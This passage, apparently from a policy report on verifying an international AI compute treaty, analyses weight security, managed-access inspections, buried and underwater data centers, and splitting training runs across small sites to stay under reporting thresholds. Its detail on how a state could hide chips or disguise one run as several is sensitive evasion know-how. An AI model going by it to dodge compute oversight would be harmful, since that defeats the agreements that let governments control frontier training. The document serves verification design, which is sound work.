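Other security measures make monitoring easier. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, copying the two-terabyte model would take about six months. Scher and Thiergart had earlier proposed a similar limit on the links between groups of chips, so that the groups could answer users' questions but not take part in a large training run. They also suggested using strong security to keep a model inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. Thiergart later led the work on the SL5 draft, so at least one of its authors thinks security and verification can support each other.

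A specification from the European standards body ETSI calls for tamper-resistant logs and a verifiable history of how a model was trained, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). A company would use these records to investigate a break-in, and inspectors could also use them to choose which work to recompute.

### Where a ban and an exemption go wrong

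Most of the SL5 measures could breach a ban on concealment if national technical means include cyber collection, but nearly all are compatible with it if those means cover only collection from outside the host's territory.

The problem remains under the narrower definition because some security measures limit what satellites can see. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. An operator worried about a similar attack might put a protective roof over its cooling equipment, which would prevent foreign analysts from counting the units in satellite images.

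An agreement that exempted anything done for security would permit a roof built to block surveillance, but also a secret cluster in a disguised building, since a government could say the disguise was there to deter thieves. Honest states could also cover their buildings, so a covered building would no longer be a strong sign of a violation.

### Exempting data but not the site

Drafters could exempt some security measures based on what they hide. Paragraph 4 of the sample clause might add: "Measures that protect model weights, data or the content of computation do not breach this Article if other Parties can still detect the site and estimate its size and daily electricity use."

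If a laboratory builds a windowless, shielded hall with filtered power and no internet connection, the exemption covers all of these measures. If it then encloses its cooling towers, the exemption does not apply to the enclosure, because the towers show how large the site is.

Rules on electricity data need the most careful wording. Very detailed readings can reveal something about the work, and monthly totals are too coarse to show a short run, so daily totals are a reasonable compromise. The meter would have to measure all the power entering the site, before the filters that hide its fluctuations. This would be easy to design into a new building, but adding it later might require inspectors to examine the wiring.

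This rule would settle most cases without an argument about motives. It would not help with the protective roof, which has a real security purpose and also hides the size of the site.

### Declaring a measure and making up for it

If a security measure would also hide activity, as with the roof, the host could declare it in advance and offer another way to check what it hides. This extends the sample clause's duty to supply information, but has the host make the offer before construction, when it can still change the design.

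Suppose that the roof, like the canopy in the earlier example, could hide 4,000 undeclared chips at a site with 10,000 declared ones. The host offers a meter that both sides have inspected, and analysts can use it to estimate the number of chips to within 5 percent, allowing for changes in the cooling load. The host could then hide up to 500 chips, which would need 46 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling. With neither the roof nor the meter, it could have hidden 1,000, so the bargain leaves the other side better informed than before.

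The meter does not measure electricity that bypasses it, so inspectors would have to look for generators and extra cables. The parties would also need a way to decide whether an offer was good enough. A host that could decide alone might offer something worthless, while a rival that could reject every offer could block the host's security measures.

The parties could avoid both outcomes by agreeing in advance on a list of acceptable replacements. The host could choose any check on the list, and refusing all of them would be a violation. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation. The other side would then have grounds for a complaint without having to prove that the roof hid anything.

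### Managed access

Some disputes will require an on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection through a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings or rooms to inspect. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

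Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a secure data center holds no more than its declared 10,000 chips. At 32 chips to a cabinet, a common arrangement, there should be 313 cabinets. Staff turn off the screens, and the inspectors count the cabinets and choose 30 for staff to open. If the host has packed extra chips into a tenth of the cabinets, the inspectors have about a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one of those.

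The SL5 draft could accommodate inspectors, because it lets people without the highest clearance enter if a cleared employee escorts them throughout and staff log what they do. It bans wireless devices, so inspectors would need wired instruments that both sides trusted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a valuable technique. Covering screens and limiting conversation would therefore matter more in an AI laboratory than counting the rooms inspectors enter.

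The convention's timetable would be too slow for AI. A host government has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling almost twice in that time. The draft's own 24-hour limit is more suitable. Governments also have little experience with challenge inspections, because no member of the convention requested one in its first 25 years. They have practiced managed access in exercises, but a host with something to hide would be a harder test.

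### Keeping AI sites apart from military ones

Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI sites away from military ones. A good reason to do so is that managed access would be easier if inspectors had fewer unrelated secrets to avoid.

A navy might plan to install 10,000 chips at a submarine base for logistics. Inspectors who came to count them would have to pass the docks, so the navy would have a good reason to refuse or delay the visit. If it put the chips 20 kilometers away, with a separate entrance and power supply, inspectors could count them without seeing a submarine. The navy also could no longer cite the submarines as a reason to put a cover over the building.

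An agreement could set a minimum distance between new clusters and military bases. According to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), US federal reviews of foreign investment in data centers can already depend on how close the site is to listed military installations. Two governments could exchange similar lists, although neither would include its secret bases.

Separation would reduce the number of difficult inspections but not eliminate them, because some military computing has to stay on bases and records of chip use are just as revealing wherever the chips are.

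### What each side would accept

Supporters of the SALT clauses should accept the exemption for protecting data, because a single theft of model weights could defeat a ceiling that took years to negotiate. The MIRI draft would need this exemption as long as its definition of national technical means includes "cyber".

Supporters of agreed monitoring would emphasize replacement checks and managed access more. A sealed data center with few exits suits their designs. Harack and colleagues propose physical enclosures that would keep a model from leaving a site undetected, which would help protect the host from theft and the other parties from secret transfers.

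Scher and Thiergart concede that international cooperation might not be needed, at least in the short term, if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved the American lead. But companies do not expect to be ready for SL5 before 2028, and security at American laboratories would not stop China from training its own models.

Deterrence advocates disagree most sharply with the SL5 project. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage by a rival superpower, the attacker SL5 is designed to defeat. SL3 would suit them better, since it keeps out criminals but not a superpower.

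A trial could measure how much strong security reduces outside visibility. RAND recommends pilot versions of its secure data centers, and two allied governments could use one for this trial. Analysts from the visiting country would estimate the number of chips from satellite images and daily electricity totals, both before and after the security measures were installed. A separate team would then inspect the site under managed access while trying to learn as many unrelated secrets as possible. If the estimates hardly changed, an agreement could exempt those measures without requiring replacement checks. If the inspectors learned useful research ideas, the host would have good grounds to allow instruments on site instead of people.

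## Underground, hardened and dispersed data centers

The sample clause would give a host 60 days to either remove a canopy that hides its cooling equipment or agree to keep supplying the missing information. A host can't remove the mountain above a buried site, so these sites need rules that apply before construction begins.

Burying a site does not necessarily conceal it. The missile silos that SALT II limited were underground, and both governments had hardened them (reinforced them to survive an attack), but satellites could still count the lids. A data center's location conceals something relevant only if it keeps other parties from learning that the site exists or how large it is. A company can have good reasons for choosing such a location.

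### Why companies bury and scatter data centers

Cooling is one reason to build data centers underground or underwater. The Lefdal data center in Norway occupies a former mine and draws cold water from a fjord, and the Chinese company Tencent has built a data center in mountain tunnels in Guizhou. Neither site is secret. In 2018 Microsoft lowered 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney and recovered them two years later. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* reports that cooling took 3 percent of the power in an earlier Microsoft test, compared with 25 to 40 percent at older air-cooled sites on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024, but the Chinese company Highlander runs underwater modules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai that gets most of its power from offshore wind.

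Companies spread out their data centers so that one failure does not stop a service. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three separate zones within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

Protection from attack became a more pressing reason in 2026. In March, Iran attacked two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and also damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. Six months later, according to Mint's *Decoded*, Amazon said it could not restore data held only at two of the sites.

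In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attack as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips. Ukraine then struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

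Data centers are easy to disable because their generators and cooling units stand in the open. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article by Stokel-Walker republished in Ukrainian, reports that when a Russian attack destroyed a data center in Kyiv on 23 September, only about one in 20 of the company's customers suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in three other countries. An industry analyst in the article also suggests putting screens around exposed equipment and hanging nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Those nets would also hide the cooling units from treaty monitors.

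### What burial cannot hide

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. A 100-megawatt site must therefore get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, whether it stands in a field or inside a mountain. Rock conducts heat too slowly to carry it away, so a buried site needs air shafts or flowing water. If the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on its way through, the site needs

100,000,000 watts / (4,200 joules per kilogram per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 2,400 kilograms per second

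That would fill an Olympic swimming pool about every 17 minutes. The heat always escapes, though foreign sensors may not be able to distinguish it from its surroundings.

Construction is usually easier to see. If 10,000 H100s fit into 2,000 square meters, a site with 100,000 H100s might need 20,000 square meters. With ceilings six meters high, workers would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, not counting tunnels and shafts. Rock takes up roughly 50% more space once broken, so the site would produce about 12,000 truckloads at 15 cubic meters each. A disused mine would need less digging, but its owner would still have to bring in a large power supply and heavy cooling equipment.

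These data centers also need a steady supply of staff and spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. According to the study of underwater data centers, repairs are the main obstacle to training a large model on the seabed. By its estimate, 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 megawatts underwater, whereas Microsoft's Orkney module used 0.24 megawatts. The owner would also need one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which other countries can track. A state would therefore be more likely to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building than on the seabed, according to the study.

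Chip purchases leave records no matter where the chips end up. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use, so there are few suppliers to monitor.

Most of the physical signs are strongest before a site starts operating. If a state finished its tunnels before an agreement took effect, foreign analysts would have to look for the digging in old satellite images.

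### How large a site could escape notice

No public estimate gives a dependable upper limit on the size of a data center that could stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. With active concealment, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site anywhere in that range could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling within days.

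They also use production figures to set a very rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Researchers could probably trace the owners of all but about a million chips, so no hidden cluster should be larger than that. A million H100s would need about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so the bound is far above the size of any plausible secret site.

Baker and colleagues write that satellites and inspections "would struggle to find" data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and whose staff keep secrets. They have more confidence in human sources. Building underground or in disguise would probably cost more than building openly and involve more accomplices, any of whom might talk. A state building underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience, which would leave intelligence agencies with only a few companies to investigate.

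### SALT II's rules on location

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* barred both parties from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and from relocating existing ones. A new silo anywhere was therefore evidence of a violation. Article IX banned launchers on the seabed and on the beds of inland waters, where satellites could not have counted them. Neither side had deployed any, so neither gave up much by accepting the ban.

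The treaty also covered preparations. A party could not store more intercontinental missiles at its launch sites than normal deployment required, defined as one per launcher. If a party converted a fixed launcher to a type under stricter limits, those limits applied as soon as the work "first definitely indicates" the conversion.

An AI agreement could adapt both provisions. It could forbid a host from keeping more uninstalled AI chips at an underground site than repairs require. It could also treat a mine as a data center from the day heavy power and cooling equipment arrives, even if the chips have not. Article IV's freeze is harder to copy, because a ban on new data centers would stop much work unrelated to large training runs.

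### Ban, declare or give notice

The table compares three rules for underground sites that hold covered chip clusters.

| Rule | What other parties gain | What an honest host loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban underground sites | Any buried cluster is a violation | Protection from attack, natural cooling | Owners of existing sites would have to move |
| Allow them if declared and open to inspection | Chip counts and a layout to check | Some secrecy | The host could leave a hall off the plans |
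| Require notice before construction | A view of the site before rock covers it | Freedom to build quickly or quietly | Tunnels have many other uses |

A ban is the simplest option to apply, but the attacks of 2026 make it hard to justify, because a government would have to tell its companies to leave expensive equipment exposed to drones.

Declaration alone works less well for underground data centers than for those on the surface. Baker lists secret rooms at declared data centers among the places a state might hide chips. Satellites can't count the halls inside a mountain, and a finished wall might have another hall behind it. The IAEA deals with a similar risk through design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with its plans, including during construction.

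Notice before construction makes such checks possible. SALT II offers a modest precedent, as it required a party to notify the other side "well in advance" of testing certain long-range pilotless aircraft. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, shows why the deadline matters. When Western governments exposed the plant in 2009, Iran argued that it only had to report a facility 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Under Iran's reading, a state could finish an entire underground plant before telling anyone.

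Missile silos were recognizable, but a new tunnel might be for a railway, a mine or a power station. Under a notice rule, an unannounced tunnel would therefore not prove a violation until something tied it to AI chips, such as a power supply far larger than the tunnel's stated purpose required.

For data centers on land, notice and inspection together look better than a ban. A ban makes more sense underwater, because few honest companies need large AI clusters there. The rule below is an illustration, like the sample clause.

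> A Party shall notify the other Parties at least 180 days before work begins on an underground site for a covered chip cluster, or on converting an existing site to that use. The notice shall give the location, power supply and layout. Inspectors may compare the site with the layout during and after construction. No Party shall place a covered chip cluster underwater.

Highlander could continue to operate underwater modules as long as they stayed below the size of a covered cluster.

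Dispersed sites need no similar rule if each is large enough to declare. But replacing one large site with many small ones makes undeclared chips harder to find, even if the company didn't intend to hide them, because there are many more small data centers to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

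### The temptation to attack during construction

The usual view is that hardened silos made nuclear war less likely, because a country that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate had less reason to fire early. A hardened data center could have the opposite effect if a rival is relying on the threat of sabotage. The rival loses its last means of stopping the project once the site is finished, so it may prefer to attack before then.

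The earlier condition for attack can include s, the chance that an attack works. A rival should attack if

p × s × L > C

Suppose again that L, the harm from leaving a superintelligence project alone, is ten times C, the cost of attacking. If an attack on an unfinished site has an 80 percent chance of success, the rival should attack when it puts p, the chance that the site houses such a project, above 12.5 percent. If burial cuts the chance of success to 20 percent, p has to exceed 50 percent. A rival that puts p at 30 percent would therefore attack during construction but not after the site was finished.

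A rival would learn from a notice of construction when this period begins, so notice without inspection could make an attack more likely. Inspectors would have to start early and bring the rival's suspicion below 12.5 percent before the site became hard to destroy. Ukraine's strike on the unfinished Sberbank site shows that a government may attack a data center under construction, although Ukraine was already at war with Russia. Burial would not guarantee the site's safety afterward either, since the United States bombed Fordow in 2025 with its heaviest bunker-penetrating weapons.

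Supporters of the SALT clauses could accept hardened data centers, treating them like missile silos, if other parties could see the entrances and estimate the power supply. Such sites are more difficult to accept under the MIRI draft, because deep burial would weaken its threat of military force.

Supporters of agreed monitoring consider access to a data center more important than its depth. Once inspectors have confirmed that a tunnel has only two entrances, it may even be easier to guard than a large building. Baker and colleagues recognize that a government could use a list of declared data centers to choose targets. They reply that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk.

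Researchers at Epoch AI already find large data centers through building permits and company documents, so a duty to give notice, like a ban on concealment, would probably burden China more than the United States. That weakens an objection arms control skeptics would raise, that American companies would announce their buried sites while China built others in secret.

Deterrence advocates have the most to lose from hardening, and the attacks of 2026 make hosts less willing to leave their data centers exposed. Negotiators might treat protection against drones differently from protection against a major power. Screens around generators can stop small drones but not a heavy missile, so an agreement could permit them if the host supplied the information they hid. The agreement could also restrict deep burial. Hosts would then be safer from militias and regional wars, but a superpower could still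 strike their data centers. A host that expected war with a superpower would therefore still want to build deep underground.

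## Splitting AI training across undeclared sites

A rule that applies only above a certain size gives people a reason to stay just below that size. Under the MIRI draft, nobody has to declare a room with 15 H100s, or 100 such rooms in 100 cities. But if all the rooms train one model, together they can do as much computing as a data center that inspectors would monitor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the term "compute structuring" for cases where a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Some bank customers similarly split large cash deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports that American banks must file on cash transactions of more than $10,000. US law makes this a crime and requires a bank to add together the cash transactions it knows one person has made in a day.

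Daley treats a hidden cluster as a detection problem and a run divided among firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Suppose three cloud companies in three countries each perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP for the same customer. Satellites have photographed all three data centers, and each company keeps honest records. The total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the draft's ceiling of 10^24, but nobody will know unless someone compares the records and shows that the work went into one model. If the customer uses small undeclared sites instead, inspectors also have to find the sites.

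### SALT II's ban on circumvention

In Article XII of SALT II, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner."

Article XII's reference to other states worried America's European allies. Soviet negotiators had sought a ban on transferring strategic weapons and technology to other countries, and the allies feared that Moscow would use the article to object to American help with cruise missiles. The United States told its NATO allies in June 1979 that the article would not affect existing cooperation. In July 1980 it agreed to sell Britain the Trident C-4 missile. SALT II limited the launchers for this missile on American submarines, but the sale was a poor test of the article because the United States had not ratified the treaty.

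Article XII of SALT II was too general to settle a dispute like this, because it did not specify when helping an ally became circumvention. The Standing Consultative Commission also could not rule against either government. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let one party accuse another of splitting up a cluster, but a bank with 15 chips in each of 100 branches might have ordinary reasons for spreading them out. The accuser would need evidence of what the chips were doing together or why their owner had separated them.

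SALT II's rule on silo size is a more useful precedent. The 1972 limit on width and depth allowed a silo's volume to grow by 52 percent. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* instead capped the increase in volume at 32 percent, however the party divided it between width and depth. It also measured the increase from the silo's original size, so a party could not exceed the cap by enlarging the silo in several steps. An AI agreement could likewise count all the computing that goes into a model, however the developer divides it among sites or over time.

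### What distributed training has achieved

In distributed training, chips at separate sites work on the same model and exchange their results over a network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that large companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one of their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though it expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Those sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, so they would be easy to find, and inspectors would only have to add up the work done across all of them.

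Small companies and volunteers also pool chips over the internet, which is more relevant to undeclared sites. The table compares four of their models with Grok 4, which xAI trained in the conventional way. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4. The other totals use a standard approximation, in which tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

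| Model | Hardware | Weights | Training FLOP | Share of the draft's 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.6% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Consilience | Chips from approved participants | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | At least eight B200 chips per participant | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
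| Grok 4 | Centralized | Not public | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times the ceiling |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run of this kind. Their model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two models learned from different data.

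Pluralis-8B had a closer comparison, a centrally trained reference model. According to *Agora* (2026), the two models' prediction errors fell at almost the same rate throughout the 40-day run, even though some of Pluralis-8B's machines failed. That is good evidence that a small model can learn well without being trained centrally, but the contributors' network was slow by frontier standards. At the same pace, the network would have needed more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

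Covenant-72B, the largest run, required each participant to have eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together are about as fast as 18 H100s. Every participant that met this requirement would have had a cluster large enough that the MIRI draft would require declaring it. No public run has yet come close to 10^24 FLOP using only sites below the draft's limit.

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth as much computing as training Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports a similar gap for earlier internet-trained models. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, although several small data centers might manage it. This is reassuring for an agreement that bans only frontier-sized runs, but a stricter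 ceiling also prohibits smaller runs, which are easier to distribute. The MIRI draft's ceiling is 500 times lower than Grok 4's total, and Covenant-72B has already reached almost half of it.

Figures for the extra cost vary widely. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could easily pay even if splitting a run among 20 data centers cost 30 percent more, though that number is only an illustration. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as a centralized one, extrapolating from experiments on much smaller models. A threefold cost would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government determined to have a secret model.

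### How quickly small sites add up

If each chip at a site with 15 H100s achieves 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second, the site performs

15 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP a day

The table shows how long one such site, or 100 of them, would take to reach the three thresholds in the draft by Scher and colleagues. These times don't include any delay from slow connections.

| What the draft requires | Threshold in FLOP | One site | 100 sites |
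|---|---|---|---|
| Report the run and get approval | 10^22 | 19 days | Under 5 hours |
| Do not train an existing model further | 10^23 | 193 days | 2 days |
| Do not train a model at all | 10^24 | 5.3 years | 19 days |

At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, the 19 days for a prohibited run would fall to less than eight.

Slow connections can leave chips waiting for data. If this cut the work done each day by two-thirds, the 100 sites would need about 58 days to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. The chips can also stay busy while the model learns less from each operation. The sites would then still reach the ceiling in 19 days, but with a weaker model than one data center would have produced. The draft sensibly counts operations performed, because the parties would probably never agree on how much splitting the run had weakened the model.

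### The draft's answers

Before starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must report it and supply the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The reporting threshold is 100 times lower than the 10^24 FLOP ceiling above which runs are prohibited, so a developer who divided a prohibited run among three cloud companies would still have to report every part.

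The limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of finished models. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025, and many were public, so the limit is meant to prevent large changes to them. The draft doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each fall below the limit but would total nine times the limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, but a rule that counted them together would be clearer.

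Under the draft's definition, a covered chip cluster can include chips at different sites. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together." The last condition has no minimum speed or maximum distance. One hundred rooms of 15 H100s each, training one model, are therefore a single cluster of 1,500 chips, and the owner would have to move them into declared facilities. Article V also forbids owners to network small stocks into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. The arrangement would clearly be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

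A cluster is also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. Chips must hold the model in memory during training, so this limits what a small site can contribute. The version of the definition on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has no memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimates that adding a memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret distributed run and requires five times as many sites. More sites would mean more purchases and more people who might reveal the run.

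Article VIII restricts research on distributed methods that would let developers build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The restriction would be hard to enforce, partly because companies have ordinary reasons to do such research, including power shortages at individual sites. Lidin and colleagues have also published their model and its intermediate versions under an open license. A ban could slow further progress, but it could not withdraw research that is already public. Checking compliance would depend on interviews, auditors inside laboratories and whistleblowers.

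Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if distributed training methods keep improving, governments could also lower the limit on cluster size, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. A lower limit would bring more small businesses under inspection. Barnett warns that a competent adversary might defeat the internet providers' checks. Rahman also thinks monitoring internet traffic is likely to be ineffective, and has more confidence in chip registries, memory limits, whistleblowers and inspections.

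The draft requires parties only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips, not to keep a full registry, because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to be unaccounted for once owners have declared their clusters. This seems optimistic given their own estimate that smugglers have brought at least 100,000 H100s into China. The 1,500 chips in the example are only 1.5 percent of that number. A registry of new sales would at least make it harder to add to this stock.

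*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a broader objection from the scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that governing AI computing would require unrealistic control over all distributed computing. This is overstated for large models, because advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers. The objection is stronger against a very low ceiling, since Pluralis-8B's contributors mostly used consumer chips, which governments could not easily register.

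Distributed training also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Participants could join and leave Covenant-72B while it was training, so losing one would not have stopped the run. A rival would have to find and disable many sites, or find and stop the people coordinating them.

### Which rule needs which monitoring

Drafters could write a general ban, a rule for adding up computing, a reporting duty for cloud companies, or a rule on work done abroad. They could add up computing by who controls the chips or by which model the chips train, and the table lists these two methods separately.

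| Wording | What counts | Monitoring needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on circumvention | Anything that defeats the agreement's purpose | Evidence of intent, mostly from insiders or intelligence agencies | Parties can disagree about what it covers |
| Aggregation by common control | Computing directed by one company or government | Ownership, lease and payment records | Misses volunteers and some front companies |
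| Aggregation by common model | All computing that goes into one model | Job records, saved weights and recomputation | Needs records from every site |
| Reporting by cloud companies | Each customer's total use | Verified identities and a body that combines the reports | Misses people who own their chips |
| Liability for runs abroad | Computing that a party's companies or agencies order in another state | Records from host countries, contracts and payments | A host outside the agreement may refuse to help |

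A rule that adds together the computing done at sites under common control works well for a company with several data centers. Control would need to mean directing the work, because otherwise a cloud company would have to add up the jobs of thousands of unrelated customers. The rule works badly for projects like Pluralis-8B, whose contributors owned their machines independently.

A common-model rule would cover both cases. Inspectors could use the saved weights to check that each stage of training began where the previous one ended, even if the stages took place in different countries. The parties would still need to decide when two models count as one, since engineers can combine separately trained models. The rule would not detect work done at undeclared sites.

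Cloud reporting would help expose a run like the one divided among three companies. The draft already requires monitoring of large cloud data centers, including when customers from outside the agreement rent their chips. But the technical body would need to recognize when the same customer uses different companies. If it required a report on anyone using more than 10^22 FLOP in 30 days, a customer running ten H100s continuously at 40 percent of their top speed would just reach the threshold. Many ordinary businesses would appear in the reports, which is a good reason to leave out the content of their work.

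Training done abroad needs its own rule, because the part of a prohibited run that a host country sees may be permitted on its own. The draft's training ban covers any entity within a party's jurisdiction, but two governments could each claim that the other was responsible for a foreign customer's work. Its research rules are clearer, since they cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and make each government responsible for its part. The training rules could do the same. If the host had not joined the agreement, investigators would need to rely more on the customer's home government, or on records of payments and chip exports.

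The common-model rule looks like the best basis for an agreement, with the cloud reports and liability for work abroad supplying some of the evidence. The following text is another illustration:

> All operations used to train a model after this Agreement enters into force count toward one total, regardless of how many sites, owners or states are involved or how often training stops. Chips that work on the same model count as one covered chip cluster, wherever they are. Each Party shall require cloud providers in its territory to report to the technical body the verified identity and total use of any customer that uses more than 10^22 FLOP in 30 days. A Party is responsible for training in its own territory and for training that its agencies, companies or residents direct in another state. No Party shall falsify or withhold records to make one training run appear to be several.

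Paragraph 5 covers a kind of concealment that the SALT wording would miss. A government that split a training run among 100 small rooms would not need to camouflage them. It would probably use false customer names or job descriptions, which mislead inspectors but do not impede satellites.

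## Unequal monitoring capacity and a shared monitoring agency

To investigate a training run split among three countries, a government would need records from all three and satellite images of any undeclared sites. The United States and China could collect much of this themselves, but most other parties to an AI agreement could not, even if the agreement gave them the same right to do so.

A clause protecting "each Party's" national technical means formally treats all states alike but offers little to a state without satellites. If one major power jammed another's satellite, such a state could not claim interference with its own monitoring, even if it had been relying on the images. It would also struggle to prove an accusation. If the United States and China both chose to ignore a violation by a friendly government, the other parties might never learn of it.

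The Soviet Union's change of mind suggests that governments accept monitoring from space more easily once they can do it themselves. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) recounts that Soviet diplomats at the UN called American reconnaissance satellites illegal and threatened a resolution condemning them. In September 1963 the Soviet delegate dropped the usual objections. By then the Soviet Union apparently had reconnaissance satellites too, and Khrushchev had offered that July to show satellite photographs to the Belgian foreign minister. Soviet leaders may also have changed their minds because they had learned that too much secrecy was dangerous. But a government with no prospect of owning reconnaissance satellites has less reason to drop its objections.

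### The satellite agency France proposed

In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed that the UN create an International Satellite Monitoring Agency. The French government (1978) argued in a memorandum that observation satellites, especially military ones, had already become very precise. France wanted to put that technology at the service of every country, in three stages:

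1. The agency would set up a center to interpret images that states gave it.
2. It would build ground stations to receive data directly from states' satellites.
3. It would launch satellites of its own.

The parties to a disarmament agreement would decide together how the agency should help monitor it. The Security Council could also ask the agency to investigate a crisis. Later that year the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea. The United States and the Soviet bloc accounted for the 18 abstentions.

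The United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979) contains replies from 38 governments, most of them favorable. Austria wrote that almost all states were excluded from observing the nuclear weapons that threatened them, and called this a main reason for their distrust of the nuclear powers. It also thought an independent analysis might prevent a war if one superpower misread its own images in a crisis. Romania wanted the most heavily armed countries to lend the agency satellites for free. Spain warned that the agency would not be fully effective until it controlled its own launches, data and analysis.

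The United States replied that the agency was neither feasible nor desirable. It argued that governments would not let the agency's staff decide what to photograph or whether a state had cheated, and that requiring consensus among the members would paralyze the agency. Many members would not be parties to the agreement being monitored but would still want its data. Analysts would need secret information from other sources to interpret the images, and governments would not hand over raw data that revealed what their satellites could see. The agency would also have to choose satellites before anyone knew which treaties they would monitor. The United States thought the project might cost as much as the entire UN budget.

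A group of government experts under a French chairman reached favorable preliminary conclusions in 1979 and finished its 120-page *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* in 1981. The experts found nothing in international law to prevent an international organization from monitoring by satellite. Their usually quoted conclusion on cost is that the agency would need well under 1 percent of the world's yearly spending on arms. This does not refute the American estimate, because an agency that was cheap by military standards could still have cost far more than the UN was used to paying. The world was spending roughly $500 billion a year on its armed forces, so 1 percent was $5 billion, about ten times the UN's regular annual budget.

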